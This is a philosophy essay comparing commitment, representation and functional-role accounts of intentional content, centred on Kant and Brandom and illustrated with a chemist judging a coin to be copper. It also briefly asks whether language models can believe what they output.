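# Commitment, Representation and Function as Grounds of Intentional Content, and Whether Machines Can Believe

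## Beliefs, judgments and what makes them about something

Beliefs, judgments and intentions are about things. The belief that a coin is copper is about the coin, and it is true if the coin is copper. An intention to post a letter is about the letter, and it is fulfilled if the person posts it. Philosophers call this aboutness *intentionality*. The *intentional content* of a state or an utterance is what it is about and what must be the case for it to be true or fulfilled.

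Most philosophers accept that people have mental states with content, but they disagree about what gives those states their content. One tradition, from Immanuel Kant in the eighteenth century to the contemporary American philosopher Robert Brandom, explains content in terms of responsibility, holding that to judge is to commit oneself to something. Other philosophers explain it in terms of representation, or of the role a state plays in a person's thinking and acting. The disagreement also matters for whether machines can believe. Computer programs now answer questions in fluent prose, and whether any of them believes what it outputs depends in part on what believing is.

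### Aboutness

The modern discussion goes back to Franz Brentano's *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint* (1874). Brentano held that every mental phenomenon is directed at an object, though not always in the same way: "in love loved, in hate hated, in desire desired". John Searle's *Intentionality* (1983) gave a test that is easier to apply. If a state has intentionality, one can ask what it is about or what it is a state *of*, and often what it is a state *that*. A belief about a coin may be the belief that it is copper, and a fear may be a fear of dogs. Neither question has an answer for a vague unease with no object.

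A thought or attitude can be about something that does not exist. A reader can love Anna Karenina or admire Sherlock Holmes, though neither exists, whereas Cleopatra can kiss Caesar only if there is a Caesar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* uses these cases to illustrate what puzzled Brentano, who in 1911 wondered whether thinking of something was a relation and suggested calling it "quasi-relational".

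The word "intentionality" is confusing because an intention, in the everyday sense of a plan to do something, is only one kind of state that has it. Speaks (2007), in *Intentionality*, stresses that intention is no more essential to the subject than belief is. The confusion leads to mistakes in arguments about machines. Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, points out that people move too quickly from the claim that a program has no intention to communicate to the much stronger claim that its output is not about anything.

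### Belief, judgment, assertion and intention

Philosophers use *belief* for the attitude a person has toward whatever she takes to be so. It need not involve doubt or reflection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives as examples the beliefs that we have heads and that a coffee mug is on the desk. A person can think about only a few of her beliefs at once, so belief is a standing state. A chemist who has learned that copper conducts electricity still believes it while she eats lunch or sleeps. Another person could doubt, hope or fear the same thing, so what makes her state a belief is a separate question from what gives it this content.

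A *judgment* is the act of affirming that something is so. Schwitzgebel (2008), in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, argues that a judgment can occur without the matching belief. In one of his invented cases, Ben reads an email announcing that the bridge he takes to work will close for a month, and he realises at once that he needs another route. He still drives to the bridge on each of the next two mornings. In another case, Juliet, a philosophy professor, sincerely affirms and ably defends the view that all races are equally intelligent, but her grading and what surprises her reflect the opposite assumption. Philosophers have variously said that people like Juliet switch between the two beliefs, hold only the egalitarian one, hold only the other, or hold both. Schwitzgebel thinks Juliet is somewhere between believing and not believing the egalitarian view. Invented cases cannot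 settle which diagnosis is right, but they make it hard to treat judging and believing as the same thing.

*Assertion* is a public act, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2021) describes as "the act of claiming that something is the case". It differs from belief, since a liar asserts what she does not believe and people never voice most of their beliefs. According to Marsili's *The definition of assertion*, one influential view is that anyone who asserts a proposition undertakes some commitment to its truth. One can accept this view of assertion and still deny that private belief involves such a commitment.

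An *intention* is a resolve to act, and a person can have one before taking any step. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on intention describes someone who intends to write a book review but has yet to open the book. If a belief does not fit the facts, the believer should change the belief, whereas someone with an unfulfilled intention can act to fulfill it. In *Action Norms and Practical Reasoning*, Brandom nonetheless treats the two as parallel. Belief corresponds to acknowledging a commitment to something's being so, and intention to acknowledging a commitment to doing something.

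All four differ from consciousness, the fact that there is something it feels like to be in a state. The sleeping chemist has thousands of beliefs and may feel nothing. Judgments are usually conscious, but judging that the coin is copper differs from idly running the same words through one's head because the judge takes the coin to be copper. A throbbing pain is conscious, yet many philosophers doubt that it is about anything, although Speaks notes the reply that it is about the part of the body where it hurts. Some philosophers do tie belief to feeling. Smithies holds that to believe is to be disposed to feel conviction. That thesis needs its own argument, and without the thesis, establishing whether a machine is conscious does not settle whether it believes anything.

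### Four producers of one sentence

Suppose that a chemist, a parrot, a sorting machine and a language model each produce the sentence "This coin is copper".

- The chemist weighs the coin, measures how much water it displaces, works out the density and says the sentence to a colleague.
- The parrot has had a trainer who gave it a seed whenever it made these sounds in front of something copper-coloured. It now makes them at the sight of coins, kettles and pipes.
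- The sorting machine passes each coin through a magnetic field. If the reading falls within a range that an engineer chose, the machine drops the coin into a bin and prints the sentence on a label.
- The language model receives a typed description of the coin's colour, density and behaviour near a magnet, along with the question of what metal it is, and outputs the sentence as its answer.

A language model is a neural network, in effect a very large set of adjustable numbers, that takes in text and gives a probability to each possible next *token* (a word or a piece of one). Its developers first train it on a huge body of writing. The network predicts the next token, and a program compares the prediction with the actual token and adjusts the numbers slightly to make that token more probable. The developers then train the model further using scores that people, other models or automatic checks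 give its answers, which makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. When someone uses the finished model, software typically picks a token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. This process, called *sampling*, can produce different answers to the same question. The model works only from its numbers and the text in its *context window*, which is the limited amount of instructions, conversation and documents it can take in at one time. A conversation ordinarily doesn't change the numbers, so nothing carries over to the next conversation unless software stores text and puts it back into the window. Many models can also use *tools*. The model outputs a request, such as for a web search or a calculation, and other software carries it out and puts the result into the window. An *agent* is a model with tools and a task.

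People who agree about all of this still disagree about whether the model's sentence means anything. Leighton traces much of the dispute to rival theories of meaning. Some critics hold that such output is literally meaningless, while others count the models as taking part in language. Leighton also treats it as common ground that the models have no beliefs. This is premature, because some theories of belief do not imply it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on belief, the philosopher Daniel Dennett accepted that even a sufficiently sophisticated chess-playing machine would have beliefs.

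### What a theory of content has to explain

Any theory of content has to explain how a person's mental state can be about something outside that person. The chemist's belief is a state of the chemist, but it is about a coin that may be in a drawer in another city. People also think about dinosaurs, which no longer exist, and about numbers, which have no location.

A theory of content also has to allow for error. Crane (1998), in *Intentionality as the mark of the mental*, observes that causal theories have had great difficulty accounting for misrepresentation. These theories build the content of beliefs out of regularities like the one between smoke and fire, but smoke that occurs without fire is not a mistake. Most British pennies in circulation are steel under a thin copper plating, and the parrot will make its usual sounds when shown one. It has made a mistake if the sounds mean that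 the coin is copper, but not if they mean only that the coin is copper-coloured, which is what the trainer rewarded. A theory of content should tell us what decides between these. A chemist who judged the coin to be copper by its colour alone would have made a mistake, and she would admit it as soon as a magnet picked up the coin.

Content is also *fine-grained*, meaning that two beliefs can attribute the same property to the same thing and still differ. Hesperus and Phosphorus are two names for the planet Venus. Someone who does not know this can, without any error in reasoning, believe that Hesperus is shining but not that Phosphorus is. Similarly, copper is the element with atomic number 29, but a child can believe that a coin is copper without having heard of atomic numbers. A theory that distinguishes beliefs only by the objects and properties they concern will treat such beliefs as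 the same.

Finally, beliefs can support or conflict with one another. If the chemist believes that the coin is copper, she has reason to believe that it conducts electricity, and she cannot consistently believe that it is pure zinc. Much of the dispute over content depends on which of two ways we describe this. The first is that believing one thing, and believing that it implies another, typically *causes* belief in the other. The second, which the philosopher Nick Zangwill favors, is that anyone with those two beliefs *ought* to believe the other thing, even if they never draw the conclusion.

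### Original and derived, practical and discursive

Brentano claimed that only mental phenomena have intentionality, or aboutness. Maps, words and petrol gauges look like counterexamples, since a gauge's needle is about the amount of fuel in the tank though the needle has no mind. Philosophers usually reply by distinguishing two kinds of intentionality. A system has *original* intentionality if it is about something in its own right, and *derived* intentionality if it is about something only because others interpret it or use it that way. The gauge's intentionality is derived, because engineers built it and drivers read it. Many philosophers think that language's intentionality is derived too. On one well-developed proposal, words get their meaning from what speakers intend their hearers to come to believe, so a sentence's intentionality depends on a mind's. Searle also thinks that language's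 intentionality is derived, and according to *Speech acts and intentionality* in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he regards the mind's intentionality as biologically more basic. Brandom is among those who reject this view.

The sorting machine's label seems to get its content much as the gauge's needle does. The language model's sentence is harder to classify, since no engineer chose it and no user wrote it, although people wrote the text that the model learned from and people read what it produces. Some philosophers would reject the distinction between derived content and content that something has in its own right. Dennett argued that natural selection designed human beings much as engineers design machines, so human aboutness is derived too. *Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006) replies that Dennett's discussion fails to establish this for the contents of thoughts. Anyone who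 uses the distinction still has to explain what it is to have content in one's own right.

Brandom also distinguishes two forms of directedness. *Practical intentionality* is the directedness of skilled dealing with things, as when a cat stalks a bird, adjusts to its movements and pounces. *Discursive intentionality* belongs to states and claims whose content is expressed by a that-clause, such as a chemist's judgment that a coin is copper. The cat is clearly after something, but it is much less clear whether it takes its target to be a bird, or food, or just something small that moves. The chemist's judgment has a definite content, and philosophers in the commitment tradition aim to explain content of this kind.

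### Grounding content in something else

To *ground* content is to say what makes a state have the content it does. Laws and people's readiness to accept a banknote make it worth ten pounds. Those facts differ from the printing process that caused the note to exist and from the watermark that shows it to be genuine. A theory that grounds content tries to identify the facts that give the belief that a coin is copper its content, and it must do so without assuming content elsewhere in the explanation. Jerry Fodor, a leading defender of the representational view, held that aboutness could not be among the ultimate properties of nature: "If aboutness is real, it must really be something else." Speaks finds two responses in the literature to the possibility that every such attempt fails. Some philosophers conclude that beliefs do not exist, just as there is no phlogiston, the substance that chemists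 once thought burning things gave off. Others conclude that intentionality is real and has no further analysis.

Philosophers have focused mostly on three candidates for the ground of intentional content. These can be combined, and Fodor, for one, accepted both functional role and representation, so the question is often which of them is most basic.

On the *functional-role* view, the chemist's state is the belief that the coin is copper because of its place in a pattern of causes and effects. Tests and testimony tend to cause it, and together with her desires it tends to cause certain actions and further beliefs. Its physical makeup matters only so far as it supports that pattern, much as a hard drive can be made of plastic or steel.

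On the *representational* view, the chemist has an inner state that stands for the coin's being copper. It does so because states of that kind are connected to copper through causation, the information they carry or their biological function. Her belief is false when she is in that state and the coin is some other metal.

On the *commitment* view, a chemist who judges that a coin is copper makes herself answerable for its being copper and for whatever follows from that, whether or not she has noticed what follows. The content of her judgment consists in what it commits her to, what would entitle her to it and what it rules out.

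## Kant: judging as something the judge answers for

Kant laid the ground for the commitment view in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781, revised 1787). He asked how sensations can add up to an awareness of objects such as coins, and answered that this takes an ability to judge. Kant rarely described judging as taking on a responsibility, but Brandom thinks this is the best way to understand him. Brandom's own theory of content draws heavily on that interpretation.

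### Why judgment comes first

Logicians before Kant usually started with concepts. They assumed that a person had the concepts *coin* and *copper*, explained the judgment that the coin is copper as joining the two, and then explained inferences as sequences of judgments. Kant reversed this order. He describes concepts as predicates of possible judgments and holds that we can use them only to judge (A68–70/B93–95). *Body*, for instance, is a concept because it can serve in judgments such as "every metal is a body". It seems to follow that nobody could have the concept *copper* without being able to judge, rightly or wrongly, that something is copper.

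In the passages collected as *From Kant's Critique*, Kant also rejects the logicians' definition of judgment as "the representation of a relation between two concepts". The definition does not fit "If the coin is copper, it conducts electricity", which relates two judgments. It also does not say what the relation is, and a person can have coins and copper in mind together without taking any coin to be copper.

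At A126 of the *Critique of Pure Reason*, Kant calls the understanding, the part of the mind that judges, a faculty of rules. The concept *copper* is a rule in that it determines which things a person may group together as copper and what she may then think about them. Kant later points out that a rule for applying rules would itself need applying, so at some point a person must judge, without a further rule, that a case falls under a rule. He calls this a talent that people can exercise but no school can teach. A chemistry student may know every test for copper and still be bad at telling whether a particular coin has passed one.

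### From sensations to an object

Suppose the chemist picks up the coin. She sees a reddish-brown colour, feels a weight in her palm, and hears a clink when she drops the coin on the bench. In the *Critique of Pure Reason*, Kant calls the mind's capacity to receive such sensations *sensibility*, and its capacity to produce representations itself *understanding*. He uses *representation* for anything from a sensation to a thought.

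Kant first claims that the chemist cannot sense that the colour, the weight and the clink belong together. Her mind has to combine them, which Kant calls *synthesis*. He calls this an act of *spontaneity*, meaning that the mind does the combining itself, not that it acts on impulse.

The combined items form a single thought only if they belong to one consciousness. Suppose one person sees the coin's brown colour, another feels its weight in the dark and a third hears it clink from the next room. None of them is thereby aware of a coin that is brown, heavy and clinking. Kant says that the "I think" must be able to accompany all my representations. The chemist need not keep telling herself that she is thinking, but she must be able to. If I could never attach "I think" to a representation, it would, Kant says, "be nothing to me". He calls this self-consciousness *apperception*, and the *unity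 of apperception* is the belonging together of a person's representations in one consciousness.

The chemist can think of herself as the one who both saw the colour and felt the weight only because she can put the two together. She does not discover this unity by looking inward and finding a self, because the awareness that comes with each perception varies from one to the next and, Kant thinks, has no relation to a single subject. Being able to combine representations therefore comes before knowing oneself as the same person throughout.

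Kant then connects the unity of the mind to objects by defining an object as "that in the concept of which the manifold of a given intuition is united". An *intuition* is a direct awareness of a particular thing, and its *manifold* is the variety of what the senses supply. So the colour, weight and clink are features of an object for the chemist because she unites them under the concept *coin*. Haugeland (2024), outlining Kant's argument in *Giving a Damn*, draws the consequence that any object of intuition must also be a possible object of judgment.

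Kant's own example of a judgment is that bodies are heavy. Someone who has lifted many things may come to associate holding them with a feeling of weight. If she had only this association, she could say only that she feels a body's weight when she holds it up. When she says that the body *is* heavy, she claims that the body and its weight go together "in the object, no matter what the state of the subject may be". Similarly, the parrot that makes the sounds "This coin is copper" associates a colour with some noises, while the chemist makes a claim about the coin, which is false if the coin is plated steel.

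### Responsible for and responsible to

Brandom (2016), in *Panoramas of Mind and Meaning*, argues that Kant had a new idea of what separates creatures with minds from everything else. Descartes had thought that minds were made of a special kind of stuff. On Brandom's reading, Kant thought that judging and acting are special because people are responsible for them. This would explain why Kant starts with judgments, since a judgment is the smallest thing for which anyone can be responsible. A chemist can be right, wrong or unjustified in judging that a coin is copper, but not in merely thinking *copper*.

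Brandom supports this with an argument he finds partly in Kant and more fully in the German logician Gottlob Frege. If judging were just applying the concept *copper* to the coin, then anyone who said "If the coin is copper, it conducts electricity" would already have judged that the coin is copper. Yet a person can accept that conditional while believing the coin is zinc. So putting a judgment's content together is different from endorsing it, which Brandom identifies with committing oneself.

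On this reading, what the chemist is responsible *for* depends on the concepts she uses. When she judges that the coin is copper, she becomes responsible for whatever follows from its being copper, and for having some reason to think so. She is also responsible *to* the coin, because the coin determines whether her judgment is correct. If everyone in the laboratory agrees with her but the coin is steel, they are all wrong.

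Brandom takes Kant's "I think" to mark who is responsible for a judgment. He takes Kant's "the object = X", a placeholder for whatever a judgment is about, to mark what the judge is responsible to. He then explains aboutness in these terms. For the chemist to think about the coin is for her to treat it as having authority over whether her judgment is correct. Brandom's Kant therefore explains how a person can judge *that* the coin is copper before explaining how an idea can be *of* a coin, while most earlier philosophers had tried to explain them in the opposite order.

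### Three tasks and one coin

In *From Subordination, through Autonomy, to Mutual Recognition* (2015), Brandom lists three responsibilities that a person takes on when she makes a judgment. Her *ampliative* responsibility is to accept the judgment's consequences, her *justificatory* responsibility is to have reasons for it, and her *critical* responsibility is to give up commitments that are incompatible with others she holds. Brandom thinks that fulfilling these responsibilities is what Kant meant by bringing judgments into the unity of apperception.

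Suppose that the chemist is in a hurry and goes by the coin's colour. She makes three judgments, in this order:

1. The coin is copper.
2. The coin conducts electricity.
3. A magnet picks up the coin.

The second judgment follows from the first, because copper conducts electricity. She was committed to it as soon as she made the first, even if she did not think about electricity until later. Her only reason for the first judgment is the coin's colour, which is a poor reason because brass can look similar and the coin may only be copper-plated.

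The third judgment conflicts with the first, because an ordinary magnet does not pick up copper. She can't tell from the conflict alone which of the two to give up, so she might check whether a steel pin was stuck to the back of the coin. If there is no pin, she should withdraw the judgment that the coin is copper. But then she also loses her reason for thinking that it conducts electricity. She has to drop that judgment too or find a new reason for it, which is easy because steel also conducts.

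The example also shows how Brandom gets from these tasks to aboutness. The chemist's first and third judgments would not have conflicted if the magnet had picked up a different coin. When she treats them as incompatible, she treats them as being about the same coin. The same goes for inference, since the copper in one coin is no reason to think that another conducts. There would also have been no conflict within her own judgments if a colleague had made the third one. His judgment might give her a reason to look again, but the "I think" requires only her own judgments to fit together. Brandom makes the same point with animals. My judging that something is a fox rules out my judging that it is a rabbit, but it doesn't restrict you in the same way.

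### Acting on a conception of a law

Kant makes a similar point about action in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). Everything in nature works according to laws, he writes, but only a rational being can act according to its *conception* of laws. Thompson's *Normative Binding* illustrates Brandom's understanding of this contrast with the example of planets, which move according to the laws of mechanics without having any concept of them. A person who posts a letter because she promised to is acting on a principle she accepts, and she can fail to live up to it, whereas a planet cannot fail to live up to the law of gravity.

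Later in the *Groundwork* Kant says that reason must regard itself as the author of its principles, independently of outside influences. His argument concerns judging as much as acting. If a person knew that something outside her reason was directing her judgment, she would attribute the judgment to an impulse, not to her reason. For example, a chemist who learned that a hypnotist had made her think the coin was copper could no longer offer that thought as her own view of the coin, unless she found a reason for it.

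Being the author of one's principles cannot mean making them up as one goes along. The chemist decides whether to call the coin copper, but not what calling it copper commits her to. Brandom argues that if she could decide both, whatever seemed right to her would be right, and she would not have committed herself to anything.

Brandom compares this to coming of age. Young adults can suddenly sign contracts and take out mortgages, and their new freedom consists in being able to bind themselves. He holds that norms bind us only because we acknowledge them, at least implicitly. This fits a mortgage better than it fits Kant's moral law, which Kant thought binding on every rational being, whether or not they care about it. Brandom answers that being a thinker at all involves acknowledging some norms. For example, when we recognise others as users of concepts, we implicitly commit ourselves not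 to treat them as mere means to our own ends.

### Is this what Kant meant?

The best evidence for Brandom's reading is the way Kant sets up his question. Kant opens the central argument of the *Critique*, which he calls a deduction, by borrowing lawyers' distinction between questions of fact and questions of right. He asks by what right we apply certain concepts to objects, and says that explaining how we acquired them cannot answer this. The passage about heavy bodies also supports Brandom's reading, because a record of past sensations, however long, does not amount to the claim that the body is heavy.

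There is also a good deal of evidence against this reading. When Kant discusses the "I think", he writes about consciousness and combination, not responsibility. Brandom concedes that he emphasises themes that Kant often did not, and he recommends looking at what Kant does more than at what Kant says about it. A more serious problem is that much of what Kant wants to unite is sensory. For example, he treats drawing a line as a synthesis in which the mind must hold the successive parts together. Brandom's three tasks apply to whole judgments, and he deliberately leaves Kant's account of the senses aside, partly because he thinks it conflates several distinctions.

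It is also doubtful that a person can fail to achieve the unity of apperception. People often hold incompatible beliefs without noticing, and they do not stop being one person. Kant says that all my representations *must* meet the conditions for belonging to one self-consciousness. He calls this principle analytic, meaning roughly that it is true by definition, so it doesn't sound like an obligation. Brandom can reply that every judge necessarily has a duty to make her judgments fit together, whether or not she succeeds. This makes his reading consistent, but Kant states a different claim.

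The order of explanation is also disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Theory of Judgment* agrees with Brandom that Kant treats judgment as the mind's central capacity and puts the content of whole judgments before concepts. But Brandom wants to explain a judgment's content by its role in inference, and an earlier version of the entry says that Kant puts the content first. If so, what the chemist judges explains what follows from it.

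### Synthesis as a process

Other philosophers read Kant as describing how a mind works. On this functionalist interpretation, synthesis is a process that takes in sensory information and produces thoughts, and the "I think" reflects how the process ties a person's mental states together. In *Kant's Transcendental Psychology* (1990), Patricia Kitcher argues that states belong to one mind when the contents of some depend on the contents of others. The chemist's judgment that the coin is copper depends in this way on her having seen its colour. Kant gives this interpretation some support when he says that all combination is an act of the understanding, "be we conscious of it or not", since unconscious combination is easier to understand as a process than as a person taking on a responsibility.

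Tobias Schlicht surveys this interpretation in a chapter of Kim and Schönecker's *Kant and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). He reports that Andrew Brook called Kant the "intellectual godfather" of cognitive science. Kant refused to say what minds are ultimately made of, and Brook takes this to anticipate the modern idea that different materials could carry out the same mental functions. In the same collection, Richard Evans describes a computer program based on Kant's theory.

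Wilfrid Sellars, who strongly influenced Brandom, suggested in a 1970 lecture that the mind's spontaneity might be only relative. A computer starts working when it receives outside input, but what it does next depends on its own program, and for all Kant had shown, a thinking being might be like that. *A cybernetic theory of persons* traces Sellars's attempt to fit Kant into a scientific picture of the world partly to behaviourist psychology and to Norbert Wiener's work on feedback loops. Robert Pippin objects that Kant's account of thinking rules out such a computer-like thinker from the start.

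Schlicht raises three problems for the functionalist interpretation. Kant regarded matter as only the way things appear to us, so he could not have thought that matter ultimately does the thinking. Modern functionalists usually add that physical states carry out the mind's functions, which Kant would have rejected. And spontaneity may not be something a physical mechanism could carry out. The first two problems affect Brook less than they seem to, because one can describe what a mind does and leave open what it is made of. The third is more serious. Schlicht quotes Henry Allison's complaint that Brook's account leaves out the self-conscious character of thinking. On Allison's view, the chemist is aware of herself as judging, and does not just end up with a judgment after her mind has processed some information.

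The two interpretations are at least partly compatible. A process could explain how the chemist came to drop the judgment that the coin is copper, and it could still be true that she ought to have dropped it. The functionalist interpretation fits Kant's account of perception better, particularly the combining that happens without our noticing. It fits less well with his claim that someone who judges "the body is heavy" is saying more than that certain sensations have gone together, because a description of the process doesn't by itself establish what would make the result a mistake.

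### Answering to other people

Critics sometimes say that Brandom has read Hegel back into Kant. Brandom agrees that the idea of responsibility to other people is Hegel's rather than Kant's. He writes that Kant understood the making of a unified self as "an individual affair", and that Hegel turned it into a social practice in which people recognise one another as able to take on responsibilities and to hold others to theirs. The responsibility Brandom finds in Kant is to the object.

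Other people do have a place in Kant's theory. Near the end of the *Critique*, he says that we can tell conviction from mere persuasion by seeing whether we can communicate a judgment and find that it holds for everyone's reason. If the chemist's colleagues all reject her judgment, she has reason to suspect that something peculiar to her produced it. This makes her colleagues a test of her judgment, but not the reason that she is committed to anything.

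Hegel's change matters because Kant's account leaves open how concepts get their definite content. The chemist can bind herself by calling the coin copper only if *copper* already has a definite content that is not up to her. According to Brandom, Kant assumes that a judge always has such concepts, though he allows that our own activity helps to form them. On that assumption, a castaway who has the concept *copper* can commit herself to a coin's being copper with nobody there to hold her to it. But if Hegel is right, her judgment commits her to something only because of a practice in which people hold one another responsible.

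## Brandom: believing as undertaking a commitment that others track

Brandom sides with Hegel on this, and much of his theory describes how people hold one another responsible for what they claim. He starts from Sellars's remark in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956) that when we call a state knowledge, we are not giving "an empirical description" of it but placing it in "the logical space of reasons". A neuroscientist might describe everything that happened in the chemist's brain when she identified the coin. Someone who says the chemist *knows* the coin is copper adds that she can justify saying so.

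Brandom extends Sellars's idea about knowledge to belief, including false and unjustified belief. He thinks that anyone who believes that the coin is copper holds something that can be a reason for other claims and that others can ask her to justify. This is a substantial step, because one can agree that knowledge requires justification and still think that a belief gets its content from something else, such as a causal connection with copper.

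### Commitment and entitlement

Brandom calls being committed or entitled to a claim a *normative status*, and taking someone to be committed or entitled a *normative attitude*. In football, being offside is a status, and an official who raises her flag shows that she takes a player to be offside. A player can be offside even if every official misses it, but nobody would ever be offside if people had not played football and held each other to its rules. Brandom thinks that commitments and entitlements depend on people's attitudes in a similar way. The comparison is imperfect because football has a rulebook. Brandom argues that explicit rules cannot be the source of all norms, since people can apply a rule correctly or incorrectly.

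In *Objectivity and the Normative Fine Structure of Rationality*, a chapter of *Articulating Reasons* (2000), Brandom uses a toy game to explain why believing or asserting something should involve commitment. Each player has a box and puts in it the sentences she asserts. For the box to hold beliefs, and not just sentences, putting one sentence in must sometimes oblige the player to put in others. If she puts in "The coin is copper", she ought to be ready to put in "The coin is metal". Brandom allows that someone might have an isolated belief from which nothing follows, such as that cows look goofy. But if all the sentences were like that, we could learn nothing else about the player from knowing what was in her box.

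The game also needs a second status, *entitlement*. Players can ask one another for reasons, which would be pointless if they always had a right to the claims they were committed to. Someone who guesses that the coin is copper is as committed to that claim as someone who has tested it, but only the person who tested it is entitled to it.

Brandom has compared commitment and entitlement to obligation and permission. Laurier (2009), in *Making "Reasons" Explicit*, argues that this comparison cannot be right, and doubts that commitment is a normative notion at all. One difficulty is that we normally assume people are permitted to do whatever they are obliged to do, but the person who guessed is committed to a claim that she is not entitled to. Brandom could give up the comparison without changing much else, but he must keep the idea that people can fail to live up to their commitments.

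Brandom holds that people grant one another entitlement by default and take it away when someone raises a good challenge. Otherwise every claim would need a defence before anyone could rely on it, and nobody could get started, because the defence would consist of further claims. A colleague can challenge the chemist by asking for her evidence or by making a claim that conflicts with hers. She can respond by giving reasons, by referring him to someone else who has them, or by withdrawing her claim. Brandom says only that demands for reasons are proper in some circumstances, so his view does not require her to answer a colleague who keeps asking "How do you know?" after every reply.

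Entitlement can also pass from one person to another. When the chemist says that the coin is copper, her colleague may repeat it on her word. If someone challenges him, he can look for his own evidence or refer the challenger to her. The chemist has therefore taken on some responsibility for what other people say. If it turns out that she was guessing, everyone who relied only on her loses their entitlement too. Brandom first stated this account in *Asserting* (1983, reprinted in 2019).

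Brandom calls this tracking *scorekeeping*. In *Action Norms and Practical Reasoning* he says that the significance of a speech act is the change it makes to the commitments and entitlements that people attribute to others and acknowledge themselves. MacFarlane argues in *pragmatism inferentialism* that if Brandom's theory explains meaning through practice in any demanding sense, it does so because keeping score is something people do. Brandom sometimes suggests instead that the theory is practical because inferring is something people do.

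### Good inferences and conflicts

The chemist's commitments depend on which inferences are good. "The coin is copper, so it conducts electricity" is a good inference, but if we replace "copper" with "wood", we get a bad inference of the same logical form. Sellars called inferences like the first one *material inferences* because the concepts in them make them good.

For Brandom, treating the inference as good is part of having the concept *copper*, and the general statement "All copper conducts electricity" puts into words what people were already doing. Many logicians would instead say that this statement is a premise the speaker has left out, and that the inference is good only because the conclusion follows logically from the full set of premises. Brandom develops his approach in *Semantic Inferentialism and Logical Expressivism* from ideas in Frege, Sellars and the British philosopher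 Michael Dummett.

Brandom distinguishes inferences that preserve commitment from inferences that preserve entitlement. He regards the first kind as a generalisation of deductive reasoning and the second as a generalisation of inductive reasoning. The inference from "The coin is copper" to "The coin conducts electricity" preserves commitment, so anyone who accepts the first claim and refuses to accept the second has made a mistake. If we know only that the coin's density is about 8.9 grams per cubic centimetre, we have some reason to think that it is copper, and in the right setting this may entitle us to say so. But it does not commit us to saying so. Some alloys of copper and nickel have almost the same density, so a cautious chemist could accept the measurement and make no claim about the metal.

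Brandom uses the two statuses together to define conflict between claims. Two claims are *incompatible* if commitment to one precludes entitlement to the other, as with "The coin is copper" and "The coin is zinc." People can still be committed to both, and often are, which is a problem for them precisely because both commitments remain in force.

Brandom then defines a kind of entailment in terms of incompatibility. Let Inc(*p*) be the set of all claims incompatible with *p*. Then

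*p* entails *q* if and only if Inc(*q*) ⊆ Inc(*p*).

*p* entails *q* if everything incompatible with *q* is also incompatible with *p*. For example, "The coin is copper" entails "The coin is metal", because anything that rules out the coin's being metal, such as its being wooden, also rules out its being copper. The reverse does not hold, because "The coin is zinc" is incompatible with the coin's being copper but not with its being metal. Brandom thinks any inference that is good in this sense also preserves commitment, and any inference that preserves commitment also preserves entitlement. He says one can argue for this ranking but does not do so there.

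Inferences between sentences would not be enough to make any of them about coins. The chemist can see a magnet pick up a coin and say so without inferring it from anything else. Brandom includes such cases in a claim's inferential role by taking "inferential" broadly. He argues that anyone who applies a concept endorses the step from the circumstances in which she applies it to the consequences of applying it. He thinks relations among sentences could be enough for the content of, at most, some abstract mathematical concepts.

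### Keeping score on a colleague

Suppose the chemist, Ruth, says that a coin is copper. Her colleague Anil, who has not examined the coin, keeps score on what she says about it. Ruth later connects the coin to a battery and a bulb, sees that the bulb stays dark, and says that the coin does not conduct electricity. Anil believes that copper conducts.

| Move | Commitments Anil attributes to Ruth | Entitlements Anil attributes to Ruth |
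|---|---|---|
| 1. Ruth: "The coin is copper." | He adds that it is copper and that it conducts. | Both, by default |
| 2. Ruth: "It does not conduct electricity." | He adds that it does not conduct, and deletes nothing. | He deletes both, and grants none for the new claim. |
| 3. Anil: "But copper conducts. Why do you think it's copper?" | No change | None. Ruth owes him an answer. |
| 4. Ruth: "Its density is 8.9, and a magnet doesn't attract it." | He adds these two results. | The two results only |
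| 5. Ruth: "I see, it's varnished. I take back what I said about it not conducting." | He adds that it is varnished, and deletes that it does not conduct. | All her remaining commitments |

At the second move, Anil leaves Ruth's earlier claim in place because she has not withdrawn it. She is now committed both to the coin's conducting electricity and to its not conducting, but she has lost her entitlement. If Anil tracked only Ruth's commitments, he could see that she had contradicted herself but could not represent what was wrong with that.

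Ruth's answer at the fourth move is good, but it does not restore her entitlement to say that the coin is copper. In Brandom's two-stage assessment, Anil first works out what Ruth has some claim to be entitled to, then removes whatever is incompatible with her other commitments. "The coin is copper" passes the first stage because of her measurements, but fails the second until she takes back her statement that the coin does not conduct.

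Anil's own score changes too. If he told a third colleague after the first move that the coin was copper, he was entitled to say so on Ruth's word. He loses this entitlement at the second move and recovers it at the fifth. Someone who did not know that copper conducts electricity would have kept a different score and seen nothing wrong at the second move. In Brandom's account, each person keeps their own score, and people can compare and argue about their scores, but no score is official.

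The score also doesn't determine what Ruth does, since she could instead have withdrawn the claim that the coin was copper. In *Reasoning and Representing*, Brandom (2025) quotes the American philosopher Gilbert Harman's remark that "there is no such thing as deductive inference". Harman meant that logic is about what follows from what, while inferring is something people do when they change their minds. Brandom agrees that relations of implication and incompatibility constrain but do not determine how people should revise their commitments.

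### Two senses of "believe"

When Ruth first said that the coin was copper, she had not thought about electricity, so in one sense she did not believe that the coin conducted it. In another sense she did, because it follows from something she had said, and Anil could fairly have told someone that Ruth was counting on the coin to conduct.

Brandom explains this by distinguishing two kinds of commitment. Ruth *acknowledges* the commitments that she is prepared to avow and use in her reasoning. She is also *consequentially* committed to whatever follows from these, whether or not she realises it. The word "belief" covers both, which is one reason Brandom prefers to talk about commitments. A person who accepts the axioms of arithmetic is consequentially committed to all their theorems, including those nobody has proved. It would be strange to say that she believes them all, but we can still say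 that she would be wrong to deny any of them.

We need both notions. To predict whether Ruth will use the coin to bridge a gap in a circuit, we have to know what she acknowledges, and to tell whether she has contradicted herself, we have to know what follows from it. The distinction also helps with fine-grained content. A child who calls a coin copper is consequentially committed to its being made of the element with atomic number 29, but she acknowledges only that it is copper.

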